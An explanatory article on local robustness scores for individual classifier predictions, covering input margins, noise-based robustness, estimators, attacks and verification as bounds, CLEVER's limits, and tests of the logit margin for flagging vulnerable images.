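# Using local robustness scores to judge individual classifier predictions

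## What is a local robustness score, and what is it used for?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "frog" or "airplane" for a photograph. A local robustness score measures how much the input, or the classifier itself, could change before the predicted class for that input changes. A low score means that a small change could be enough. The score is called "local" because it describes a single prediction, unlike accuracy, which describes the classifier as a whole.

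Interest in single predictions comes mostly from settings where one mistake can have serious consequences. *Robustness quantification* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2025) starts from medical diagnosis and self-driving cars, where someone relying on a model with 99% accuracy still wants to know whether a particular prediction is among the 1% that are wrong. A robustness score measures how easily the prediction would change, which does not directly answer that question. Experiments are needed to find out whether predictions that change easily are also wrong more often.

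### Logits, probabilities and the decision boundary

For an input x, a neural-network classifier first computes one raw number per class, called a logit. With K classes the logits are f₁(x), …, f_K(x), and the predicted class, written ŷ(x), is the one with the largest logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one, by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

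pₖ(x) = exp(fₖ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)).

Logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 become probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The 0.66 is the classifier's confidence in its prediction. The logit margin is the gap between the two highest logits, here 1.0. How far the input could move before the class changed also depends on how fast the logits change with the input, so neither the confidence nor the margin is enough to determine it.

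The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two leading classes tie. It is like a border on a map of all possible inputs, and crossing it changes the predicted class.

### Three kinds of score

The input margin is the distance from an input to that border, or in other words the size of the smallest change that flips the prediction:

d(x) = inf { ‖δ‖ : ŷ(x + δ) ≠ ŷ(x) }.

Here δ is the change to the input and ‖δ‖ is its size, which researchers can measure in several ways. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) uses the largest change to any single input value. For an image, the margin is then the number of brightness steps by which an attacker must be allowed to shift each pixel to change the prediction. The margin is a worst-case measure because a single small change that flips the prediction is enough to make it small, even if changes in all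 other directions are harmless.

Average-case robustness asks about typical changes. It is the probability that the predicted class stays the same when random noise η is added to the input:

p(x) = P[ ŷ(x + η) = ŷ(x) ], with η drawn from a stated noise distribution.

The noise is usually Gaussian with a chosen standard deviation σ. A score means little without σ, because almost all predictions stay the same when σ is tiny and few do when it is very large.

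Model-perturbation robustness leaves the input alone and alters the classifier. The reason for doing so is that the probabilities a classifier has learned are never quite the true ones. The training set may have been small, or the model's assumptions crude. There may also be distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data the classifier meets in use, as when one hospital adopts a classifier that learned from another hospital's records. Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests*, surround the learned probability distribution P, which covers classes and input features jointly, with a neighbourhood B(δ) of other distributions. At δ = 0 the neighbourhood contains only P, and it grows as δ grows. One simple choice of B(δ) holds every mixture that gives weight 1 − δ to P and weight δ to any other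 distribution whatever. The score is the point at which the neighbourhood first includes a distribution that disagrees:

r(x) = inf { δ : some distribution in B(δ) predicts a class other than ŷ(x) }.

The two researchers call this approach robustness quantification. Its advantage is that nobody needs to estimate how far P is from the truth, which is nearly impossible without labelled data from the new setting. The score measures how much error P could contain without changing the prediction, regardless of how much it actually contains.

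### Why a number and not a verdict

Much of the research on robustness tests whether any input within a set distance of a given input receives a different class. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2024) uses two points to show what this test misses. A small random change to the input would keep the predicted class about 99% of the time at point A, but only 1% of the time at point B. The test still counts both points as equally non-robust, because each has at least one neighbour with a different class.

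For someone worried about a noisy camera, A is nearly safe and B is very unsafe. The difference is smaller against an attacker, who deliberately searches for the 1% of nearby inputs that flip A's prediction. A larger region of such inputs is still generally easier to hit, although Han and colleagues note that the ease of finding a flip also depends on the search method, which they set aside. The input margin is also a graded score, but it measures the distance to the nearest input that is classified differently. A could therefore have a tiny margin despite its 99% if it lies right beside a thin sliver of another class. Which score is more suitable depends on which changes the user expects.

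### What people do with the scores

The most direct use is to flag fragile predictions in real time, which Ngnawé and colleagues want to do to reduce risk, set priorities and monitor a system in operation. Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, suggest sending the least reliable predictions to an expert and automating the most reliable ones. When several classifiers are available, Lassance and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models*, use the scores to decide which classifier's prediction to adopt for each input. The scores can also guide which data to label or test, on the assumption that a fragile prediction marks a region the classifier has learned badly. Han and colleagues compare scores between classes to see whether a model is much more robust for some than for others. An engineer can also combine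 many local scores to estimate how often the classifier will fail in use.

### Would it change, or is it wrong?

These uses serve two different goals, vulnerability detection and error detection. Vulnerability detection means finding unaltered inputs whose predicted class a small change could flip. It differs from catching an attack under way, where someone has already altered the input. Error detection means finding wrong predictions. An operator who fears tampering needs vulnerability detection, while a clinic deciding which cases a doctor should recheck mostly needs error detection.

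A prediction's robustness does not determine whether it is correct. For example, an invented classifier labels tumours malignant if they measure more than 20 mm, and benign otherwise. It labels a malignant tumour of 20.5 mm correctly, but the prediction is fragile because a measurement half a millimetre shorter would change it. Its prediction for a malignant tumour of 8 mm is wrong but robust, since the measurement would have to grow by more than 12 mm to change the label.

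A better cutoff would not eliminate such cases. Detavernier and De Bock point out that two instances with identical features can belong to different classes, so even the best possible classifier makes mistakes. For example, a classifier that uses only size will assign the same class and robustness score to a benign 8 mm tumour and a malignant one. Both predictions in the example of points A and B are also correct, even though almost any small change to the input would flip one of them.

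The terms used in the literature can obscure the distinction. Han and colleagues call a neighbour "misclassified" when the classifier gives it a different class from the original point. That is reasonable if the original prediction was right and the change was too small to alter the true class. But if the original prediction was wrong, the classifier may be right about the neighbour it classifies differently.

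A tester can check whether an input is vulnerable with only the classifier, by altering the input and seeing whether the predicted class changes, but needs the true class to check whether a prediction is an error. For a fixed distance ε, the vulnerable inputs are by definition those with an input margin of at most ε, so the exact margin detects them perfectly. The only difficulty is that computing it for a large network takes an impractical amount of computation. No local robustness score has a comparable guarantee for detecting errors.

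### How researchers grade a score

Suppose a robustness score ranks five of a classifier's predictions from least to most robust, and in that order they are wrong, right, wrong, right, right. How well did the score separate the wrong predictions from the right ones?

One common measure is the AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen error has a lower robustness score than a randomly chosen correct prediction. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The five predictions form six pairs of one error and one correct prediction. The error has the lower robustness in five of those pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

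The AUROC averages over every possible threshold, but a user has to pick one. FPR@95 is the share of harmless cases flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the cases the user is looking for, so lower is better. Only two of the five predictions are errors, so catching 95% of the errors means catching both, which also flags the correct prediction ranked second. One of the three correct predictions is therefore a false alarm, and FPR@95 is 0.33. At the same FPR@95, if 1,000 of 10,000 inputs are vulnerable, the user catches 950 of them but also has to check nearly 3,000 harmless ones.

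For error detection, many researchers prefer the accuracy-rejection curve. Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar proposed it in *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option* (2010) with medicine in mind, where making no prediction is often safer than making a doubtful one. The evaluator sets predictions aside one at a time, lowest score first, and recomputes the accuracy on those that remain. The AU-ARC is the average height of the curve. Here is the curve for the five predictions, next to the curve from a perfect order, which would set both errors aside first.

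| Predictions set aside | Accuracy, order given by the score | Accuracy, perfect order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average (AU-ARC) | 0.80 | 0.87 |

Accuracy dips at the third row because a correct prediction is set aside while an error stays in. Ordering the predictions at random would give, on average, an accuracy of 0.60 at every step and an AU-ARC of 0.60. The AU-ARC in the example is about three quarters of the way from that value to the AU-ARC of a perfect order.

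No order could have reached 1, because the curve has to start at the classifier's plain accuracy. On a large test set, a classifier with accuracy a can reach an AU-ARC of at most a(1 − ln a). An AU-ARC is therefore hard to interpret on its own. A random order gives 0.88 for a classifier that is right 88% of the time, and 0.88 is also about the best that any order can give for one that is right 55% of the time. In their comparison of robustness and uncertainty scores, Detavernier and De Bock tried eight scores on a naive Bayes classifier, a simple model that treats the features as independent within each class. All eight had AU-ARCs between 0.46 and 0.52 on data from a poll about healthy ageing, and above 0.99 on breast-cancer data. The AU-ARCs differed far more between the datasets than within either one, so a fair comparison of scores uses the same classifier and the same test data.

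The average can also hide the fact that the best classifier or score depends on the rejection rate. In one simulation by Nadeem and colleagues, a support vector machine was about 87% accurate and a random forest about 85% when no cases were rejected, but the random forest was more accurate when half were rejected. On one dataset in the work on generative forests (a probabilistic relative of random forests), Detavernier and De Bock found that three model-perturbation scores did best overall, but a measure of uncertainty was clearly better at a rejection rate of around 40%. A hospital whose doctors can review one case in ten should look at the accuracy at a rejection rate of 10%, since most of the AU-ARC comes from higher rates, which would give the doctors more cases than they could review.

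## How are the scores computed, and how accurate are cheap estimates?

Scores based on changing the input take a lot of computation because there are so many possible changes. For example, each small colour image in CIFAR-10, a standard test set, consists of 3,072 numbers, and a change can alter all of them at once. Model-perturbation robustness is easier to compute because Detavernier and De Bock reduce it to finding the smallest root of a non-increasing function of one variable. Users mostly have to rely on estimates for average-case robustness and the input margin, and the errors can be large enough to change which predictions users flag.

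### Counting flips under random noise

The simplest way to estimate average-case robustness is the Monte Carlo method, which means drawing random noise many times and counting. The user adds M independent noise samples to the input, runs the classifier on each noisy copy, and takes the fraction of copies that keep the original class. This works for any classifier, even one whose inner workings are hidden. If the true value is p, the standard error of the estimate is

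√( p(1 − p) / M ).

The error does not depend on how many numbers the input contains, but making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many runs. Han and colleagues found that the estimate took around 10,000 runs per image to stabilize for small networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

An invented example with two classes shows why the number of draws matters. The logits are linear functions of the input, and the predicted class leads by 1. The gradient of that lead has norm 5, so the lead shrinks by at most 5 per unit of distance. Moving straight towards the decision boundary reduces the lead to zero after 1/5 = 0.2 units, which is the input margin in straight-line distance. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 is added to every input value, only the part along the gradient affects the lead. The resulting change in the lead is normally distributed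 with standard deviation 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The prediction flips if the lead falls by more than 1, or two standard deviations. The average-case robustness is therefore Φ(2) = 0.977, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

For a CIFAR-10 image, the noise would have a total length of about 5.5, nearly 28 times the input margin. The noise still leaves the prediction unchanged 97.7% of the time because random noise in thousands of dimensions almost never points straight at the boundary.

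Suppose an operator flags every prediction whose average-case robustness is below 0.97. This prediction should just pass. But with 100 draws, the standard error is 0.015, about twice its distance from the threshold, and the operator will wrongly flag it about 19% of the time. A prediction with a true value of 0.95 should be flagged, but will pass about 26% of the time. With 10,000 draws, the standard error falls to 0.0015, and the operator will almost never flag the first prediction wrongly.

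A standard error gives the typical size of the error in an estimate, but some users want a guaranteed lower bound. *Quantifying Classifier Utility under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) uses Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any classifier. With M draws, the true value is at most √(ln 20 / 2M) below the estimate at 95% confidence, which is 0.122 for 100 draws and 0.012 for 10,000. An estimate of 0.977 from 10,000 draws therefore has a lower bound of only 0.965, which is below the threshold. Raising the bound to the threshold would take about 28,500 draws. However, Hoeffding's inequality is loose for probabilities close to 1, and an exact binomial limit would be above the threshold with 10,000 draws.

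Counting also works poorly when flips are very rare. If the chance of a flip is 1 in 100,000, then 10,000 draws will probably contain none. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) estimate in *SCARCE* that counting needs about 10 million runs of the classifier to measure such a probability to within 10%. Subset simulation, which engineers have long used to study the reliability of structures, needs about 100,000. It starts with a set of random inputs, keeps the tenth that are closest to flipping, generates new inputs around those, and repeats. Each round multiplies the estimated probability by about 0.1, so five rounds reach 1 in 100,000.

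The difficulty is defining "closest to failing". SCARCE learns a measure of closeness from labelled examples of failures and non-failures. On MNIST, where a very large Monte Carlo run supplied the reference values, its average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than that of ordinary subset simulation. Several other estimators exist, including one that uses the classifier's gradients to guide the sampling, but *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025), a guide to the field, noted that there was no benchmark for comparing them. Flagging fragile predictions seldom requires this precision, because a prediction that flips once in 100,000 noisy copies is not fragile under that noise.

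### Replacing the draws with a formula

The calculation in the two-class example needed no random draws, because the logits were linear. Han and colleagues extend it to several classes and to networks that are only roughly linear near the input. Their Taylor estimator works as follows, with t as the predicted class:

1. For each rival class i, compute the lead gᵢ(x) = f_t(x) − fᵢ(x) and its gradient ∇gᵢ(x).
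2. Treat the lead as linear around the input, so that gᵢ(x + η) ≈ gᵢ(x) + ∇gᵢ(x)·η.
3. Divide the lead by the noise size times the gradient norm: zᵢ = gᵢ(x) / (σ‖∇gᵢ(x)‖). This is the lead in standard deviations, which was 2 in the example.
4. Compute the probability that a set of correlated standard normal variables, one per rival class, all stay below their zᵢ. The function that gives this probability is the multivariate normal distribution function.

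The last step avoids counting the same flip twice. Suppose there are two rival classes and the noise has a 2.3% chance of crossing each boundary. If the two boundaries lie in the same direction, the same noise crosses both, and the robustness is still 0.977. If they are at right angles, the crossings are independent, and the robustness is 0.977² = 0.955. The function also covers the cases in between, because the angles between the gradients determine the correlations. It has no closed formula, so software has to approximate it by sampling. For ten classes, this sampling is in only nine dimensions and does not require running the network again.

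With one rival class and a straight boundary, step 3 gives exactly the input margin divided by σ. Average-case robustness is then Φ(d(x)/σ), so the two scores rank all predictions the same way. They can disagree only because real classifiers have several rival classes and curved boundaries.

The Taylor estimator's main weakness is that it ignores curvature, because it uses the slope only at the input. Suppose the lead in the example also curves, falling by an extra 0.01 times the squared length of the noise. This changes neither the lead nor its gradient at the input, so the Taylor estimate is still 0.977. But noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a squared length of about 31, which lowers the lead from 1 to about 0.69 on average. The true robustness is therefore about Φ(0.69/0.5) = 0.917, well below the threshold of 0.97.

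Han and colleagues' second formula, the MMSE (minimum mean squared error) estimator, deals with this by averaging the lead and its gradient over N noisy copies of the input before steps 3 and 4. The name comes from the averages, which give the linear approximation with the smallest mean squared error over the noise. In the bent example, the average lead would be about 0.69, the correct value.

For a boundary that curves like a quadratic function, Han and colleagues derive limits on both errors. With two classes, the limit for the Taylor estimator is proportional to

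σ × (largest curvature) / (gradient norm).

More noise and more curvature both make it worse. The limit for the MMSE estimator has the same form, but with the largest curvature replaced by the largest minus the average. This difference is zero when the boundary bends equally in all directions, as in the example. The two-class version is a safer guide than the published formula for more than two classes, which cannot be right in general. That formula multiplies one such factor per rival class, so a single straight boundary would make the whole product zero, however curved the others were.

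Han and colleagues compared the estimates with a 10,000-draw Monte Carlo estimate for ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10. The MMSE estimates were the closest, followed closely by the Taylor estimates, and both became less accurate as the noise increased. The MMSE estimates stayed accurate at higher noise levels for networks trained to have small gradients, presumably because those networks are closer to linear around each image.

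### Why softmax is a poor substitute

Every classifier with a softmax output already supplies a probability, so it is natural to ask whether that could replace all this work. The formulas look similar. To avoid the multivariate normal function, Han and colleagues also tried a simpler approximation,

1 / (1 + Σᵢ exp(−zᵢ)),

and putting the raw leads gᵢ(x) into it in place of zᵢ gives exactly the softmax probability. The difference is that softmax skips the division in step 3. It uses neither the noise level nor how quickly each lead changes with the input.

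In the two-class example, the first input has a lead of 1, which gives a softmax probability of 0.73. A second input with the same lead but a gradient norm of 20 also gets 0.73, although its average-case robustness is only Φ(0.5) = 0.69, compared with 0.977 for the first. Rescaling the softmax cannot give the two inputs different probabilities. Han and colleagues prove that softmax can match the simplified Taylor estimate for a linear classifier if all the leads have the same gradient norm and the user adjusts the softmax to suit the noise, but in ordinary networks the gradient norms differ.

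On CIFAR-10, the softmax probabilities were close to the average-case robustness only at very low noise, where both were near 1 for most images. The two correlated weakly for ordinary networks and only mildly for more robust ones. The logit margin, which Ngnawé and colleagues use as a substitute for the input margin, omits the same division.

### How much time the formulas save

Han and colleagues timed the estimators on 50 CIFAR-10 images, using ResNet-18 and σ = 0.1. Times are in hours, minutes and seconds, and "batched" means the processor handled many noisy copies at once.

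| Estimator | Draws per image | CPU, unbatched | GPU, unbatched | GPU, batched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 10,000 | 1:41:11 | 0:19:56 | 0:00:35 |
| Taylor | none | 0:00:08 | 0:00:02 | under 0:00:01 |
| MMSE | 5 | 0:00:41 | 0:00:06 | 0:00:02 |
| MMSE | 100 | 0:13:57 | 0:01:42 | 0:00:06 |

On the CPU, the Taylor estimator was about 760 times faster than Monte Carlo, and the MMSE estimator with 5 draws was about 150 times faster. In their text, Han and colleagues report speed-ups of only 35 and 17 times, which match the batched GPU times. These smaller figures are the relevant ones for anyone with a modern GPU, which can process 10,000 draws in less than a second per image.

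Another problem with the MMSE figure is that Han and colleagues measured its speed with 5 draws per image but its accuracy with 500. Judging by the time for 100 draws, 500 would take about 70 minutes on the CPU, not much less than the Monte Carlo estimate. They report that the MMSE estimate settles after 5 to 10 draws. That may well be true of a typical image whose lead is many standard deviations, but it is not true of predictions near a threshold. In the linear example, the average lead over 5 noisy copies has a standard error of 0.22, so the MMSE estimate will typically fall between 0.94 and 0.99. It will fall below 0.97 about 40% of the time with 5 draws and less than 1% of the time with 500, compared with 19% for a Monte Carlo estimate from 100 draws.

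The Taylor estimator has no sampling error of this kind, and it is the only one of the three that is fast on any hardware. It would be sensible to run it on every input and use Monte Carlo draws for those near the threshold, after checking on a sample of other inputs that curvature is not distorting the Taylor estimates.

### Attacks give upper bounds on the input margin

Random noise is of little use for estimating the input margin, because the closest flip may lie in a direction that noise almost never samples. An attack instead searches for a small change that flips the prediction, usually by following the classifier's gradients. If it finds a flip at distance 0.25, the input margin is at most 0.25, which anyone can confirm by running the classifier on the altered input. This distance is only an upper bound because the attack may have missed a closer flip.

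Some attacks look for any input within a fixed distance that changes the prediction, which gives little information about the margin. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduces an attack that tries to find the nearest such input, because exact methods do not scale to large networks.

Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, compared attack distances with exact margins on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, for which they could compute both. They ran seven attacks on each image and kept the shortest distance. On average it was between 2.04% and 4.65% too long, depending on the setting, which would turn a margin of 0.2 into about 0.204 or 0.209. The attack distances explained more than 99% of the variation in the exact margins, so they are nearly as good for ranking predictions from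 fragile to robust. This evidence covers only small networks, and nobody can repeat the check on a large one.

Attacks that follow gradients can also fail badly when the gradients are uninformative, a problem called gradient masking. For example, a rounding step in a network can make its gradient zero almost everywhere. The attack then has no direction to search in and returns a large distance or none at all, even though a small change to the input would flip the prediction.

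### Verification gives lower bounds

Showing that a prediction is safe within some distance requires ruling out every change up to that size. Formal verification does this by mathematical proof. α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition in 2026, uses bound propagation, which calculates limits on the values each layer of the network can take across all inputs within that distance. If the predicted class still leads every other class under the worst combination of these limits, none of those inputs can flip the prediction. The limits are often too loose to prove this, so the program then splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again.

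Each run gives a yes or no result for one distance. A user can repeat the run at different distances to find the largest one with a proof, which is a lower bound on the input margin. If the program runs out of time, the user learns nothing, since the prediction may be safe but hard to prove safe.

Marro and Lombardi show that for networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, finding a flip within a given distance is NP-complete, and proving that none exists is coNP-complete. As far as anyone knows, both problems are intractable in the worst case. Proofs are much harder to obtain than flips because a flip is easy to check once found, whereas nobody knows a comparably short proof that works for every safe prediction.

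The competition gives an idea of what is feasible. Eleven teams took part in 2026, up from eight in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), but Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still write that verification "remains an open problem". One of the 2026 tasks involved vision transformers, the type of network behind many current image models, which the task's organisers had cut down to two or three layers. These small versions classified only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, whereas the vision transformer that Han and colleagues tested was right 99% of the time.

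Programs had 100 seconds per image to prove that no change of up to 1/255 per input value (one brightness step) would flip the prediction. The task left out images that a basic method could already prove safe, so the remaining images were harder than average. The competition also included larger networks, one with 138 million parameters, but some of that network's tasks allowed changes to only a single pixel.

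Rounding also limits accuracy, however much computing time is available. Two programs that run the same network may round differently, so close to the decision boundary one may report a flip where the other does not. For this reason, Ladner and colleagues gave a separate label to flips that held only within a tolerance of 0.0001 in the network's output, and they concede that borderline cases may still depend on the software.

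### CLEVER gives neither

Attacks can overestimate the margin and verification is too slow, so a quick estimate of the lower bound would be useful. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proposed one called CLEVER in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. It is based on a theorem. If the gradient of the lead g has a norm of at most L everywhere within distance R of the input, the lead cannot fall to zero within the smaller of g(x)/L and R, so the input margin is at least that large. In the linear example, L is 5 everywhere and the bound is 1/5 = 0.2, which is exactly the margin.

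The gradient of a real network varies across the region, and L is its largest norm anywhere in that region. Nobody can compute L for a large network, so CLEVER estimates it. It draws 500 batches of 1,024 random points around the input, calculates the gradient norm at each point, and records the largest norm in each batch. It then fits a distribution from extreme value theory (the statistics of maxima) to the 500 recorded norms and uses the distribution's upper end as L. This takes 512,000 gradient calculations per image and rival class, which is a small amount of computation only in comparison with verification.

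The theorem holds for the true L but not for an estimate. If the random points miss a steep region, the estimated L is too small and the score too large, possibly larger than the margin. Goodfellow (2018) wrote in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample is a network that first applies a staircase function, rounding each input value to one of 255 levels. The rounding hardly affects the predictions, since most images have no finer gradations, but it makes the gradient zero at almost every point. CLEVER would rate the prediction as extremely robust, as if the network were constant. Goodfellow added that rounding inside the computer can unintentionally have the same effect, and that the user gets no warning.

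Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that the score is meant for designers who can see inside their own network. When calculating gradients, these designers can treat the staircase as if it passed the input through unchanged. They tested this on 100 ImageNet photographs with a 121-layer network. Against the closest rival class, the average score was 0.142 for the plain network and 0.102 with an added step that reduced the number of colour levels, so the masking no longer made the network look more robust.

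This answers the staircase example, but only for users who know that their gradients are uninformative and why. Goodfellow had already granted that such users might get reasonable estimates. His more general objection does not depend on masking, and the results in the original CLEVER paper support it. An attack's distance is an upper bound on the margin, so any score above it is certainly too high. For two of the three large image networks that Weng and colleagues tested, scores exceeded the attack distance for at most 4% of images. For the third, Inception-v3, they did so for up to 25%, although Weng and colleagues describe the excess as fairly small. On one simple CIFAR-10 network, the average score against the closest rival class was 0.599, more than twice the average attack distance of 0.262.

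## Can a score flag predictions that an attacker could change?

Nobody can compute the exact input margin for a large network, and running an attack on each input takes too long for a system that has to respond immediately. Ngnawé and colleagues therefore tested whether the logit margin can replace the input margin. The classifier already computes its logits, so this score requires only a subtraction.

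The logit margin doesn't account for how fast the logits change with the input, so it is not a distance. It can still flag the right inputs if it ranks them in the same order as the input margin does.

### Margin consistency

Ngnawé and colleagues call a classifier margin-consistent if the two margins rank all inputs the same way. With d(x) for the input margin and m(x) for the logit margin, this means that for every pair of inputs

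d(x₁) ≤ d(x₂) exactly when m(x₁) ≤ m(x₂).

They prove that margin consistency is necessary and sufficient for perfect flagging. A classifier is margin-consistent if and only if, for every distance ε, there is a logit threshold λ such that the inputs with a logit margin of at most λ are exactly the ones vulnerable at that distance.

Two invented images show why the order matters. Image A has an input margin of 6 brightness steps and a logit margin of 3, while image B has an input margin of 10 steps and a logit margin of 2. If an attacker can change each input value by up to 8 steps, the user should flag only A. But any logit threshold that flags A is at least 3 and therefore also flags B, so even a single pair in the wrong order rules out perfect flagging.

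Now suppose that every pair is in the right order. The user can set λ to the logit margin of the vulnerable input with the largest input margin. Any input with a logit margin of at most λ is at least as close to the boundary as that input, so it is vulnerable too. Any input with a larger logit margin is further away, so it is safe.

The theorem covers all values of ε, which is more than most users need. For example, if an attacker is limited to 5 steps, neither A nor B is vulnerable, so ranking them in the wrong order does no harm. The theorem also does not show whether any real network is margin-consistent.

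### Why the two margins might agree

A typical image classifier works in two stages. Most of the network turns the image into a list of numbers called features, and the last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. In the space of features, the border between classes i and j is flat, and the distance to it is

(fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)) / ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖,

where wᵢ and wⱼ are the two classes' weights. If the denominator is about the same for every pair of classes, the logit margin is proportional to the distance from the nearest border. Ngnawé and colleagues also ran their tests with the exact distance, and the results hardly changed.

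The first stage is harder to analyse. They hypothesise that it roughly preserves distances, up to a constant factor, at least in the direction of the boundary. As evidence, they found that the distance between an image's features and those of its nearest flip correlated with both margins. A limit on how fast the features can change would not be enough, because it would prevent an image close to the boundary from having a large logit margin but would still allow an image far from the boundary to have a small one.

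### Results for 32 networks

The main test used 19 networks for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100, a similar set of images with 100 classes. All of them had gone through adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the network. Most came from RobustBench, a public collection of such networks.

For each of the 10,000 test images, Ngnawé and colleagues estimated the input margin with the FAB attack, Croce and Hein's search for the nearest flip. They counted an image as vulnerable if the attack found a flip within 8/255, a change of at most eight brightness steps per input value. They measured margin consistency with Kendall's tau, the share of image pairs the two margins put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means the two rankings match, and 0 means they are unrelated.

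The logit margin worked well for 30 of the 32 networks. The exceptions were two CIFAR-10 networks, one from Ding and colleagues and one from Xu and colleagues. The margin also worked well in smaller tests on ImageNet photographs and with straight-line distances.

| Networks | Number | Threshold | Kendall's tau | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, without the two exceptions | 17 | 8/255 | 0.68–0.82 | 0.93–0.98 | 13–33% |
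| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 8/255 | 0.74–0.85 | 0.94–0.98 | 12–30% |
| CIFAR-10, Ding's network | 1 | 8/255 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 83% |
| CIFAR-10, Xu's network | 1 | 8/255 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 83% |
| ImageNet (1,000 images) | 5 | 4/255 | 0.63–0.78 | 0.91–0.96 | 25–36% |
| CIFAR-10, straight-line distance | 10 | 0.5 | 0.66–0.80 | 0.96–0.99 | 6–22% |

A tau of 0.82 means that 91% of pairs are in the right order. The CIFAR-10 network with that tau had an AUROC of 0.98. The AUROC is higher because it counts only pairs of one vulnerable and one safe image. Most of the wrongly ordered pairs must have been two vulnerable images or two safe ones, where the mistake does not matter. But tau is only a rough guide to the number of false alarms. Among CIFAR-10 networks with a tau of 0.74, FPR@95 ranged from 18% to 31%.

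Even a good score flags a lot of images. The most robust of the CIFAR-10 networks classified 92% of the images correctly. Its robust accuracy, the share of images it classified correctly and attacks could not flip within 8/255, was 68%. So between 24% and 32% of all images were vulnerable, depending on how many of the misclassified images were also vulnerable. The score's FPR@95 on this network was 18%, so an operator who wanted to catch 95% of the vulnerable images would have to flag between 37% and 43% of all images. Most of the flags would be correct, but few organisations could have a person check that many. A perfect score would not help much, because it would still flag at least 24%.

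The user also has to set the logit threshold separately for each network, by running attacks on a sample of images. Catching 95% of the vulnerable images took a threshold of 1.2 for one CIFAR-10 network and 11.0 for another.

### Two failures and a learned substitute

Xu's network had a respectable AUROC of 0.83, but a user who wanted to catch 95% of the vulnerable images would also flag 83% of the safe ones. Some vulnerable images must have had large logit margins. A user could not have expected this from the network's overall performance, since it had the highest accuracy of the 19 CIFAR-10 networks and the third-highest robust accuracy.

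Ngnawé and colleagues do not explain the two failures. Both networks came from research on training methods that enlarge the input margin directly, which may be related, but two cases are too few to tell. The straight-line test also included a network from Ding and colleagues, and its tau of 0.66 was the lowest of the ten but far from a failure. The last layer is probably not the cause, because replacing the logit margin with the exact distance in feature space raised tau only from 0.28 to 0.32 for one network and from 0.43 to 0.45 for the other.

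For these two networks, the researchers trained a small additional network to estimate the input margin from the features. They used an attack to estimate the input margins of 5,000 training images and kept 1,000 of those images for validation. The additional network had five layers of 512 units and was trained to minimise squared error. Scoring a new image requires no further attacks, so it is still fast.

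On Xu's network, the learned score raised tau from 0.43 to 0.62 and reduced FPR@95 from 83% to 33%, about the same as for the weakest of the other CIFAR-10 networks. On Ding's, tau rose from 0.28 to 0.57, but FPR@95 fell only to 51%, so about half of the safe images would still be falsely flagged. The features evidently contain information about the distance to the boundary that the logit margin lacks. A learned score might also improve on the logit margin for the other 30 networks, but Ngnawé and colleagues report it only for the two on which the logit margin failed.

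### Limits of the test

In all these results, an image is "safe" if the FAB attack found no flip within the threshold. An attack gives only an upper bound on the input margin, so some of these images may still be vulnerable. Ngnawé and colleagues checked their margins against AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks. The two methods' estimates of robust accuracy differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for CIFAR-100. These small differences are reassuring, but AutoAttack includes a version of FAB, and the comparison can't reveal flips that both methods miss.

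The results therefore show how well the logit margin predicts the outcome of an attack. The researchers say the margin provides no guarantee and suggest using it to select inputs for stronger attacks or formal verification.

The test also covered only adversarially trained networks. In an ordinary network, an attacker can flip almost any prediction with a tiny change to the input, so flagging every input would be correct but useless. Someone with an ordinary network would first have to replace it with a robust one, which is usually considerably less accurate. The CIFAR-100 networks in the test classified only 54% to 74% of images correctly.

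Very long training might also destroy margin consistency. If training continues long after a network has fitted all its training images, the features of each class tend to shrink towards a single point, an effect called neural collapse. Complete collapse would give all images of a class the same features, so the features would no longer contain information about each image's distance from the boundary. Ngnawé and colleagues raised this possibility but did not test it.

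### Detecting inputs that someone has already altered

Ngnawé and colleagues describe vulnerability detection and attacked-input detection as very distinct tasks. The two tasks have different goals, but they are mathematically connected.

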